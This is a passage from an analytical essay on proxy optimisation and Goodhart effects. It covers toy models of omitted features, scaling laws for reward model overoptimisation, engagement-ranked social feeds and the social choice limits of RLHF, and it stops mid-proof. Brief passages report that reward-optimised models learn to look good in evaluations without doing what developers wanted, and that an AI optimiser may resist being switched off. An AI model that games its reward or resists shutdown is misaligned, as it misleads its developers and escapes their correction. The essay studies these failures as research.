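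If this condition holds for every u, optimising any proxy that omits a feature can do unlimited harm. For each u, full optimisation pushes utility down to u or below if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. Compactness guarantees a highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility of at least u. But if an omitted feature can fall below its value in the state with that score, the optimiser can score higher by lowering the feature and using the freed resources elsewhere. It therefore ends up in a state with utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, the result does not hold for some proxies.

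Neth illustrates this with two features, x and y, which he calls happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Suppose x is Maya's well-being and y is Tom's, and their landlord spends a fixed budget on the two of them but surveys only Maya. Each extra unit for either tenant costs twice as much as the one before. The highest feasible total is 6.64, with 3.32 for each tenant. The landlord maximises x, which raises Maya's well-being to about 4.25 but leaves Tom's at 0, so the total is about 4.25.

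If Tom's well-being could fall to −5, the landlord would allow it. Maya would gain less than 0.1, and the total would drop to −0.68. With a lower bound of −10, the total would be −5.68. The optimiser keeps making worse trades because its score counts only one side of each trade.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a feed that optimises advertising revenue and engagement at the expense of variety and the community's well-being.

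### One procedure, two starting points

Whether the landlord has made things worse depends on where the tenants started. The table assumes that the landlord spends any spare budget on Maya before taking anything from Tom. Maya's well-being is the first term in each sum.

| | Starting at (2, 2) | Starting at (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| When the spare budget runs out | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3.58 + 3 = 6.58 |
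| At the end | 4.25 + 0 = 4.25 | 4.25 + 0 = 4.25 |

The same landlord, proxy and final state produce a gain of 0.25 in one case and a loss of 1.75 in the other. In both, the total rises while there is money to spare and falls once Maya's gains make Tom worse off. In the first column, her last gain of a quarter of a unit leaves him two units worse off.

Neither outcome is Pareto-worse than its starting point, because Maya gains. The final state is even Pareto-efficient, since nobody could help Tom without taking something from her. But suppose x and y are Maya's own income and health, and she cares about their sum. If she starts at (3, 3), she loses and nobody gains. So optimising a measure that leaves out a person mainly shifts benefits to other people, who gain less than that person loses, while optimising one that leaves out something everybody needs can make them all worse off.

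### Neth's two conditions

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm, partly because it is too weak. It holds in the landlord's case, yet the tenants who start at (2, 2) end with a higher total, because Tom's well-being can't fall below 0. The theorem shows only that there would be a loss if the lower bound were low enough.

In another respect, compactness is too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Suppose no state of the world can have a utility below −100. The set of feasible states with utility of at least −100 then includes every feasible state, even those where one feature is at minus a billion, because the compactness condition ignores the lower bounds on features. This set is unbounded, so it isn't compact. But a lower limit on utility doesn't stop the landlord from neglecting Tom. Neth shows this by rescaling x + y to lie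 between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the landlord still ends up at the same bad state.

He proposes two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Full optimisation drives every omitted feature to its minimum, so it can't reach any of these states. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off than they are today.

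The landlord's case meets Minimal Balance from either starting point but meets Actual Balance only from (3, 3). Optimising the proxy yields 2.40 fewer units of utility than the best state. Surveying Tom as well would therefore be worthwhile if it led the landlord to the best state and the survey itself reduced utility by less than that.

Sometimes the omitted feature should go to its minimum. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much true utility, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility.

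Both conditions require less of utility than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, which may have gaps. Someone who doubts that anyone can measure well-being in exact units can still accept both conditions.

The argument depends almost entirely on Actual Balance, though. Once we accept it, the loss follows in a single step, so the dispute is about whether it holds in a particular case. Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications. If its papers currently have some significance, no number of trivial papers would make up for losing that significance. That seems right for a department that is doing reasonably well. Actual Balance is much less plausible in a famine, where an aid agency that counted only calories and ignored taste and variety could still leave people far better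 off.

Neth also stresses that his results concern the long run. They don't show how quickly an optimiser starts to cause harm, and one that stops early may have produced only benefits.

### When maximising a proxy is the best policy

Stuart Armstrong argues in *All I know is Goodhart* that knowing a proxy for true utility is imperfect is not, by itself, a reason to stop maximising it. If someone has no idea which way the proxy is wrong, the possible errors cancel out, and each option's expected true utility equals its proxy score. Suppose the landlord has two renovation plans that score 10 and 8, and each score is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. On average the plans are still worth 10 and 8, so the landlord should choose the first.

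Maximising V is no longer the best bet if we know that it does worse than some default policy. Armstrong imagines a nail factory whose output is measured by counting straight pieces of metal. A powerful optimiser would produce ever more metal and ever fewer real nails. If we know this, we can rule out all the errors in V for which maximising it would do at least as well as the default, and the remaining errors no longer cancel out. Armstrong thinks that taking even this one fact into account greatly reduces the harm. A commenter doubts it, because an optimiser that avoids one bad policy may find another that also scores highly for the wrong reasons.

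In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong applies similar reasoning to conflicting goals. A robot can earn a reward in a left or a right square, but doesn't know which reward is the real one. Suppose the squares are Maya's and Tom's rooms, and the robot thinks its job is slightly more likely to be to serve Maya. It should always stay with her, because going back and forth would waste time in the corridor. Before they knew whom the robot would favour, both Maya and Tom would have preferred this policy to going back and forth, even though it seems unfair to Tom.

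The argument can fail in several ways. The robot may not be considering the real goal, or may give it a low probability because it is complicated. The real goal may also be harder to achieve than the others, so that the robot puts its effort into easier ones. And if each extra hour with the robot is worth a little less than the last, the robot should divide its time between the two rooms. Armstrong thinks such diminishing returns explain much of our fear of proxies, since twice as much friendship wouldn't make up for a world with no fun.

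The landlord's example depends on a similar effect, but with rising costs. Each unit of well-being for Maya costs more than the last, which is why the total falls. If every unit cost the same, taking one from Tom would give exactly one to Maya, and the total would never fall.

Conflict also matters less when people can share. Suppose each tenant gets 1 unit of benefit per hour when the robot is in their own room and 0.7 when it is in the kitchen. If the robot assigns a 55% probability to being meant for Maya, the expected benefit to the person it is meant for is 0.55 in her room and 0.7 in the kitchen. It therefore chooses the kitchen, where both tenants still get 0.7 even if the robot is wrong about whom it should serve. The same mistake would be more serious if visiting one tenant harmed the other.

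### Stopping, switching and settling for enough

The simplest remedy is to stop when things start getting worse, which Neth calls "chill optimization". From (3, 3), the landlord would stop at (3.58, 3), with a total of 6.58. Neth finds this remedy plausible for public policy, but it requires knowing whether true utility is rising or falling. A landlord who never hears from Tom won't notice that Tom is getting worse off. The damage may also appear only after a delay, or have a cause other than the optimisation. If the optimiser is an AI system, it may resist being switched off.

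A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* illustrates how hard it is to know when to stop optimising a proxy. Suppose your utility is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so you have never noticed that it matters and you optimise only x. Raising x from 2 to 10 increases your utility from 22 to 30. But x and y draw on a shared pool of 20, so raising x to 20 reduces y to 0 and utility to 20. The proxy, x, would look the same if the pool had been full at the start, in which case every increase would have been harmful, or if it had been unlimited, in which case you should never have stopped.

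Another remedy is to change the proxy as circumstances change. At (4, 2), a little extra money does four times as much for Tom as for Maya. If the landlord now surveyed only Tom, the total would rise until both tenants reached 3.32, when the landlord would need to switch again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of approach can reach the best state. At each stage, the proxy must cover the feature that extra resources improve most and the one they improve least, while all the others stay fixed. Neth objects that someone has to be able to measure every feature and how much it matters, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies together also helps, but they can all miss the same thing.

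The landlord could also hold omitted features constant. If Tom must stay at 3, the landlord can raise Maya to at most 3.58, which harms nobody. This resembles the earlier rule against leaving anyone below their starting point, and it works even when the landlord can't tell how much Tom's well-being is worth. But somebody still has to notice when Tom's well-being changes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of features is difficult.

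Another option is to choose an outcome that is good enough instead of the best, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If the landlord starts at (3, 3) and wants Maya to reach 3.5, he or she can do this without taking anything from Tom, for a total of 6.5. With a target of 4.2, Tom can have at most 0.70, and the total falls to 4.90. But the lower target alone doesn't protect Tom, because (3.5, 0) also meets it. Satisficing is safer if the optimiser also makes the smallest change that reaches the target.

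Some decision theorists might hope to avoid proxies by requiring only that an agent's preferences be consistent. An agent whose preferences meet certain standard conditions acts as if it were maximising some utility function, even if nobody can write that function down. Neth replies that a machine could meet those conditions and still kill everyone.

### Reward models that stop tracking quality

Developers of language models use proxies of this kind. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a "reward model" to predict the choices, and then optimise a language model to score highly on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller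 reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, a simpler method that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how such a curve can arise. A model produces a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy usually works because it ranks the good answer above the mediocre one. But it ranks the bad answer highest, so best-of-n selects a bad answer whenever the sample contains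 one. These figures imply the following averages for best-of-n.

| Number of answers (n) | Chance of picking the bad answer | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A few extra answers help by weeding out mediocre ones. A hundred make it likely that at least one answer exploits the flaw.

Gao and colleagues found that the best-of-n results fitted the formula R = d(α − βd), where R is the improvement in the large model's score, d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The improvement peaks when d is α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

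If the proxy's only flaw were independent, well-behaved noise, optimising it would improve quality less than its score suggested, but quality would keep rising, so random error of this kind doesn't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues think the proxy fails mainly on answers unlike those it was trained on. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving too far from the original model had much the same effect as stopping optimisation early.

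These experiments used a single model in place of people, so they include no disagreement between judges and can't show how much is lost by pooling conflicting opinions.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found similar curves when training language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length didn't solve the problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models rarely collapse completely and more often learn to look good in evaluations without doing what the developers wanted.

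Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a model can safely be optimised with a given amount of data. They proved in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the permitted distance from the original model or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. More optimisation therefore helps only up to a point set by the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve closely fitted the best gains, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

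Their proof also makes Armstrong's point precise. Its proxy scores each answer by its expected quality given all the data, so an answer that nobody has compared gets an average score. Under the model's assumptions, expected true quality then equals the expected proxy score, however hard anyone optimises. The harm in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from reward models that gave high scores to answers without a good basis for judging them.

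*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about highly capable AI systems that pursue a fixed objective based on outcomes. An untrained robot will probably fall over, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot with a badly specified objective might change the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, avoiding catastrophe would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. But limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount would prevent catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

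The two models differ mainly in how bad a mistake can be. In Aouad and colleagues' model, an answer chosen for bad reasons is, on average, as good as one from the original AI model. In Marklund and colleagues' model, nearly all possible outcomes are far worse than the present, so choosing one for reasons unrelated to what people want is usually disastrous. The first assumption suits a program that picks among drafts of an email, and the second suits a system powerful enough to transform the world.

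## Evidence from social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed has far more influence than a program that drafts emails, though it can't transform the world by itself. Billions of people use these feeds, and researchers can reorder the posts and see how this affects readers.

A large platform has to choose what people see. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that X, formerly Twitter, has about 42 million daily users, who together write some 400 million posts a day but each read only a few hundred. X earns money from advertising, so it wants to keep users entertained. That goal is too vague to decide between two posts, so X and most of its rivals use a proxy called engagement, which means actions such as liking, replying and sharing.

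### From predicted clicks to a ranked feed

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the core of it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*:

1. For each post, machine-learning models estimate the probability that a particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on.
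2. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen for that action.
3. It adds up the results to get the post's score for that user.
4. It puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

X released more of its ranking code in August 2026, as Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports. The table applies four of the new weights, taken from The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026), to two posts that Maya might see, using invented probabilities.

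| Action | Weight | A friend's holiday photo | A stranger's insult to Maya's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Replying | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| Reposting | 1 | 1% | 0% |
| Liking | 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| Score | | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Maya enjoys the photo and hates the insult, but the insult ranks higher because she is more likely to argue with it. The full formula also lowers a post's score if she is likely to report it, mute or block its author, or click "Not interested". If she is likely enough to respond to the insult in those ways, the photo ranks higher.

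Companies choose the weights and change them often. The 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. By August 2026, the ratio was ten to one.

### What people answer and what they believe

Two conflicts arise when a feed is ranked by engagement. The first is between what Maya reacts to and what she would choose to see on reflection. Economists call preferences that people show by their actions "revealed" and those they report "stated".

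The second conflict is between Maya and Tom, who supports the other party. If each of them replies to insults from the other side, both get more insults in their feeds, and people who want attention learn to write them. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were much more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that this effect was stronger than that of emotional language.

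Each of the two conflicts can make the other worse. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds, using a list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and obedience to rules. It measures agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

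People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those accounts' posts, X's ranking tended to favour ones expressing values the user cared less about, with a correlation of −0.15. The table shows how this differed by party and how well each type of engagement matched users' values.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
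| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement but carry a large weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they disagree with, and that the software treats those replies as interest and shows Democrats more such posts.

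The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people. The most popular posts on X mostly expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so a simpler possible explanation is that ranking by popularity suits Democrats badly whether or not they reply to those posts. In a second study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, at 0.04, while for Democrats it was still clearly negative.

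### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's engagement-ranked feed in February 2023. Their baseline was a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows, without predicting what the person will do. They collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 American users, mixed them together, and asked the users about each tweet. The questions covered the author's emotions, the user's own emotions, any hostility towards political opponents, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

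The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means the engagement feed had more of the quality measured.

| | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
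| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

If ratings of anger follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that the average tweet in the engagement feed was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. The effect on readers' view of the other side was much smaller, moving the average rating to about the 43rd percentile by the same calculation.

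These results only partly support the pessimist. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier, and overall they slightly preferred the tweets Twitter had picked for them. The ranking did worse than no ranking only on politics, where people said they wanted the selected tweets less. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement feed kept people on the site longer, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted its political content.

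Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by users' preferences instead of engagement. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and made a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement feed, and users felt less of these emotions when reading them. The new feed also contained less partisan content and hostility.

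However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and most of the fall in partisan content came from removing tweets by opponents. Maya would no longer see insults to her party but would still see insults to Tom's. Asking people what they want seems to ease the conflict within each person without much changing the conflict between groups.

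When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues gave priority to those without hostility instead of choosing at random. The resulting feed contained much less hostility without showing people more from their own side. The experiment may also understate what a platform could do, because there were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. A larger pool might include plenty of polite tweets from opponents that people would be happy to read. However, participants rated tweets one at a time in a survey, which may not reflect how they feel when scrolling.

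### The price of leaving alone

The trouble may lie with the platform itself rather than with how it ranks posts. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to measure how much college students valued TikTok and Instagram, giving them real incentives to answer honestly. They asked the usual question, how much a student would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else kept it, and also how much students would pay to have everyone leave together.

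The table combines figures for users from an early summary of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with figures for people without accounts from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *When product markets become collective traps*.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $28 | $10 |
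| What people without accounts would pay for others to leave | $67 | $39 |
| Active users who are worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

Maya can consistently demand $59 to give up TikTok and offer $28 to get rid of it for everyone, because the two amounts are measured from different baselines. Suppose a world without TikTok is worth $0 to her. Using TikTok along with everyone else is then worth −$28, since she would pay that much to end it. Leaving while everyone else stays is $59 worse than that, or −$87. She therefore keeps her account, even though she would prefer that TikTok didn't exist.

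The answers from people without accounts support this. These people are already in the situation Maya wants to avoid, and they put its cost at $67. In their 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues give social exclusion as an example of what people suffer when they don't use a popular product, and they found that fear of missing out played an important role.

Maya is in a similar position to the chess players who practise because the others do. By the measure economists normally use, TikTok benefits her by $59, but this misses the harm because it is based on everyone else staying on TikTok.

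About a third of active TikTok users and half of Instagram users were no worse off than they would be without the platform, so closing either one would hurt some people. Fewer than half of Instagram users were worse off, but users on average would still pay to have it shut down, so those who lost must have lost more in total than the others gained. Some students may also have paid for others to leave because they disapproved of how their friends spent their time, which is a preference about other people's lives. College students may depend on these platforms more than older people do.

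These results are strong evidence that a popular product can leave most of its users worse off by their own preferences, but weaker evidence against ranking. A chronological TikTok feed might also trap people if their friends were on the platform. The harm arises because each person decides separately whether to join, and a better-ranked feed could increase that harm by making the platform harder to leave.

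### Switching the ranking off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from engagement-ranked feeds to chronological ones, which should have reduced anger at political opponents if the rankings were increasing it. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers found no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Related experiments that limited reshared posts, showed less content from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

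*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may explain why. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen at random, so they could study people who switched in either direction.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues. For example, 25.2% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no effect on people's views.

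This is likely because the ranked feed had introduced people to conservative activists, whom they kept following. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts a person already follows, so it preserves this effect of the old ranking. Even the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. An experiment that only turns a ranking off can therefore miss effects the ranking has already had.

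Another possible explanation is that the people who had been using the chronological feed differed from the rest. They made up only 24% of the participants and had gone out of their way to choose that feed. They were older and better educated. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but the two groups may also have differed in personality.

A shift to the right isn't worse in itself, and Maya and Tom would disagree about whether it was. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in well-being, or in how much people disliked the other party, whichever way people switched feeds. So although Milli and colleagues found that individual tweets lowered people's opinion of their opponents, these momentary reactions may not add up to lasting change.

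### Changing what the ranking rewards

Experiments that changed the ranking's objective have had more success. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built software that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the software moved those posts up or down.

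Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Moving hostile posts down the feed narrowed this gap by about 2.1 points without reducing how often people liked or shared posts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested more objectives over a longer period. The experiment had 9,386 participants and used a browser extension to change feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. The control group kept each platform's normal ranking. The other participants each had one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

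| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion | No clear effect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which liberals or conservatives held unexpected views | No clear effect |
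| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | No clear effect |
| Add News | Added reliable news on topics that interested the user | −0.044 standard deviations |

The gap between the parties narrowed by an average of 1.5 points across all five. American affective polarisation has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. People felt warmer towards the other side, cooler towards their own, and slightly more trusting of people in general.

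The effect is still tiny and uncertain. Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance. If none of these had really changed and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual test of statistical significance. The result is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues found something similar, and because all five estimates were in the same direction. The true effect of such a change could be larger, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what people chose to post.

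The improvement came with slightly worse reported experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or challenges to stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no improvement in well-being or empathy for the other side, and no reduction in support for political violence.

The companies may lose less from a calmer feed. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X wanted to maximise time on its site, it had missed a change that would have increased that time and reduced hostility. Users may have wanted something different from either the company or the researchers.

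### Approval from both sides

A ranking can also reward posts that opposing groups both like. Suppose 80% of a forum's members are in Maya's camp and 20% are in Tom's.

| | Approval in Maya's camp | Approval in Tom's camp | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on Tom's camp | 95% | 15% | 79% |
| A plan to fix the buses | 60% | 55% | 59% |

The attack ranks first by total approval, but the buses rank first, by 55% to 15%, when each is scored by its approval in the camp that likes it less.

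X uses a more sophisticated version in Community Notes, where volunteers add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X doesn't have to ask which party they support. Its software infers each person's viewpoint from the pattern of their ratings and, in its basic form, models a rating as

rating ≈ μ + g + h + vₚvₙ,

where μ is the average rating, g is how generous the rater usually is, h is how helpful the note is, and vₚ and vₙ are the viewpoints of the person and the note. The last term is positive if the two viewpoints match and negative if they are opposed. X publishes a note only if h is high enough.

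Suppose Maya's camp has a viewpoint of 1 and Tom's has −1. Maya's camp rates a partisan note with a viewpoint of 0.4 and a helpfulness of 0 at 0.4 above the usual rating, and Tom's camp rates it 0.4 below. If 90% of the raters are in Maya's camp, the note's average rating will be 0.32 above the usual one. But the software attributes all of that difference to shared viewpoint, so the note stays hidden. Both camps rate a note with a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.4 at 0.4 above the usual rating, and X can publish it.

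The Prosocial Ranking Challenge field-tested this idea on whole feeds in its Diverse Approval group, with disappointing results. The estimated fall in polarisation was too small to distinguish from chance, and people spent less time on X. But the ranking relied on a language model's predictions of what the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable. It may have failed because those predictions were poor, and real ratings from both groups might have worked better.

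Cross-group approval also has limits that better data wouldn't remove. It gives each camp something close to a veto, so a true and important post can score poorly because one side dislikes it. It also protects only the groups it takes into account. If Maya's camp and Tom's both dislike a small minority, a post attacking that minority could score very well.

### Which comparisons test the pessimist's claim

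To test whether optimisation makes people worse off, we need to compare it with no optimisation. The chronological feeds studied by Milli, Gauthier and the researchers at Meta come closest to this. The results are mixed, and even these feeds aren't free of optimisation, because an earlier ranking may have influenced whom users follow, and people write posts with the ranking in mind. Bursztyn and colleagues address a broader question by comparing having a platform with not having one.

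Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues compare feeds ranked for different objectives. They show that the amount of hostility depends partly on what the ranking rewards. They do not show that their best feeds are better than an unranked one, so a ranking that is less harmful than X's could still do harm.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, in which researchers gave 2,000 American partisans an engagement feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed for eight weeks. The third feed reduced the influence of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), diversifying feeds in this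 way reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. This counts against the idea that a ranked feed has to be either toxic or dull, though seeing fewer toxic posts does not necessarily mean that users' lives improved.

The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences is a more general counterexample. It drew on a pool of posts that included the whole chronological feed, so by each user's own ratings it could not be worse than the chronological feed, regardless of what users thought of each other.

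## Evidence from language models trained on pooled human judgements

A social media company can rank a different feed for each user, but companies that build chatbots usually train a single model on the pooled judgements of many people. When those people disagree, the training treats their disagreement as random error around a shared opinion. If optimising for conflicting preferences causes harm, these models are a likely place to find it.

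### One reward model for everybody

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit one reward model to everybody's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the mix of answers it gave at the start. Gao and colleagues imitated this method with a large model making the choices in place of people.

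As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the reward model gives each answer a score r, chosen so that σ(r(x) − r(y)) is as close as possible to the share of people who prefer answer x to answer y. Since σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 5 predicts that 99% do.

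A single set of scores works well when people mostly agree. But suppose half of them prefer short answers and half prefer long ones. Each length wins half the comparisons, so the reward model gives both the same score. That would suit someone who doesn't care about length, but none of these users is like that. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person whom the scores describe a "mythical" user.

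With enough data and no restrictions on the scores, the reward model ranks answers by how often each one beats a randomly chosen rival. This is a form of the Borda count, the method used earlier to rank the residents' projects. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. As with any Borda count, the ranking also depends on which options are included, and Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many wordings of the same answer as separate options.

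For example, suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them in the order B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | One wording of each | Four wordings of A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 54% |
| B | 70% | 52% |
| C | 20% | 32% |

The top score has moved from B to A because a model happened to phrase A in four ways, even though nobody has changed their mind.

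### How a minority becomes invisible

Gölz and colleagues asked whether training of this kind gives users high utility on average. They put each person's utility for an answer between 0 and 1, and assume that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))), where b measures how sharply choices follow utility. At b = 5, a person picks an answer with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 0.7% of the time.

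They then measure a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵇ)/(1 − e⁻ᵇ),

however many people take part. At b = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only 40% of the average utility that was possible.

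Suppose a chatbot can lay out its answers in a hundred ways, only one of which works with a screen reader. Just under a fifth of users need that layout. They get 1 unit of utility from it and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 0.1 from any other layout and nothing from the accessible one. The average utility across all users is 0.20 for the accessible layout and 0.08 for each of the others.

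At b = 5, screen-reader users choose the accessible layout 99% of the time. The other users hardly care, so they reject it only 62% of the time. Across both groups, it wins exactly half of its comparisons. The other layouts also beat one another half the time, so the data don't distinguish the accessible layout from the other 99. A method that has to guess will probably choose one of those.

The loss occurs because a choice doesn't show how much it matters to the person making it. Screen-reader users care ten times as much as everyone else, but they can't choose their layout more than 100% of the time. Their choices differ from an even split by 49 percentage points, only about four times the 12-point difference for other users, so the distortion is 10/4, or 2.5.

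If each person judged several pairs, a method could use patterns within one person's judgements. But the same limit applies to any method that hardly ever picks an answer that loses to every other answer, including RLHF and its main rival in this research.

### Standard training and Nash learning

That rival, Nash learning from human feedback, does without scores. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half the time against every other mix the developers permit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum. At b = 5 the proof runs as follows:

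1. If a person's utilities for answers x and y are u and v, the probability of preferring x exceeds one half by at most 1.25u − 0.493v.
2. Let N be the average utility of the Nash mix and M that of the best permitted mix. Averaging over all users and answers, the Nash mix's chance of beating the best mix exceeds one half by at most 1.25N − 0.493M.
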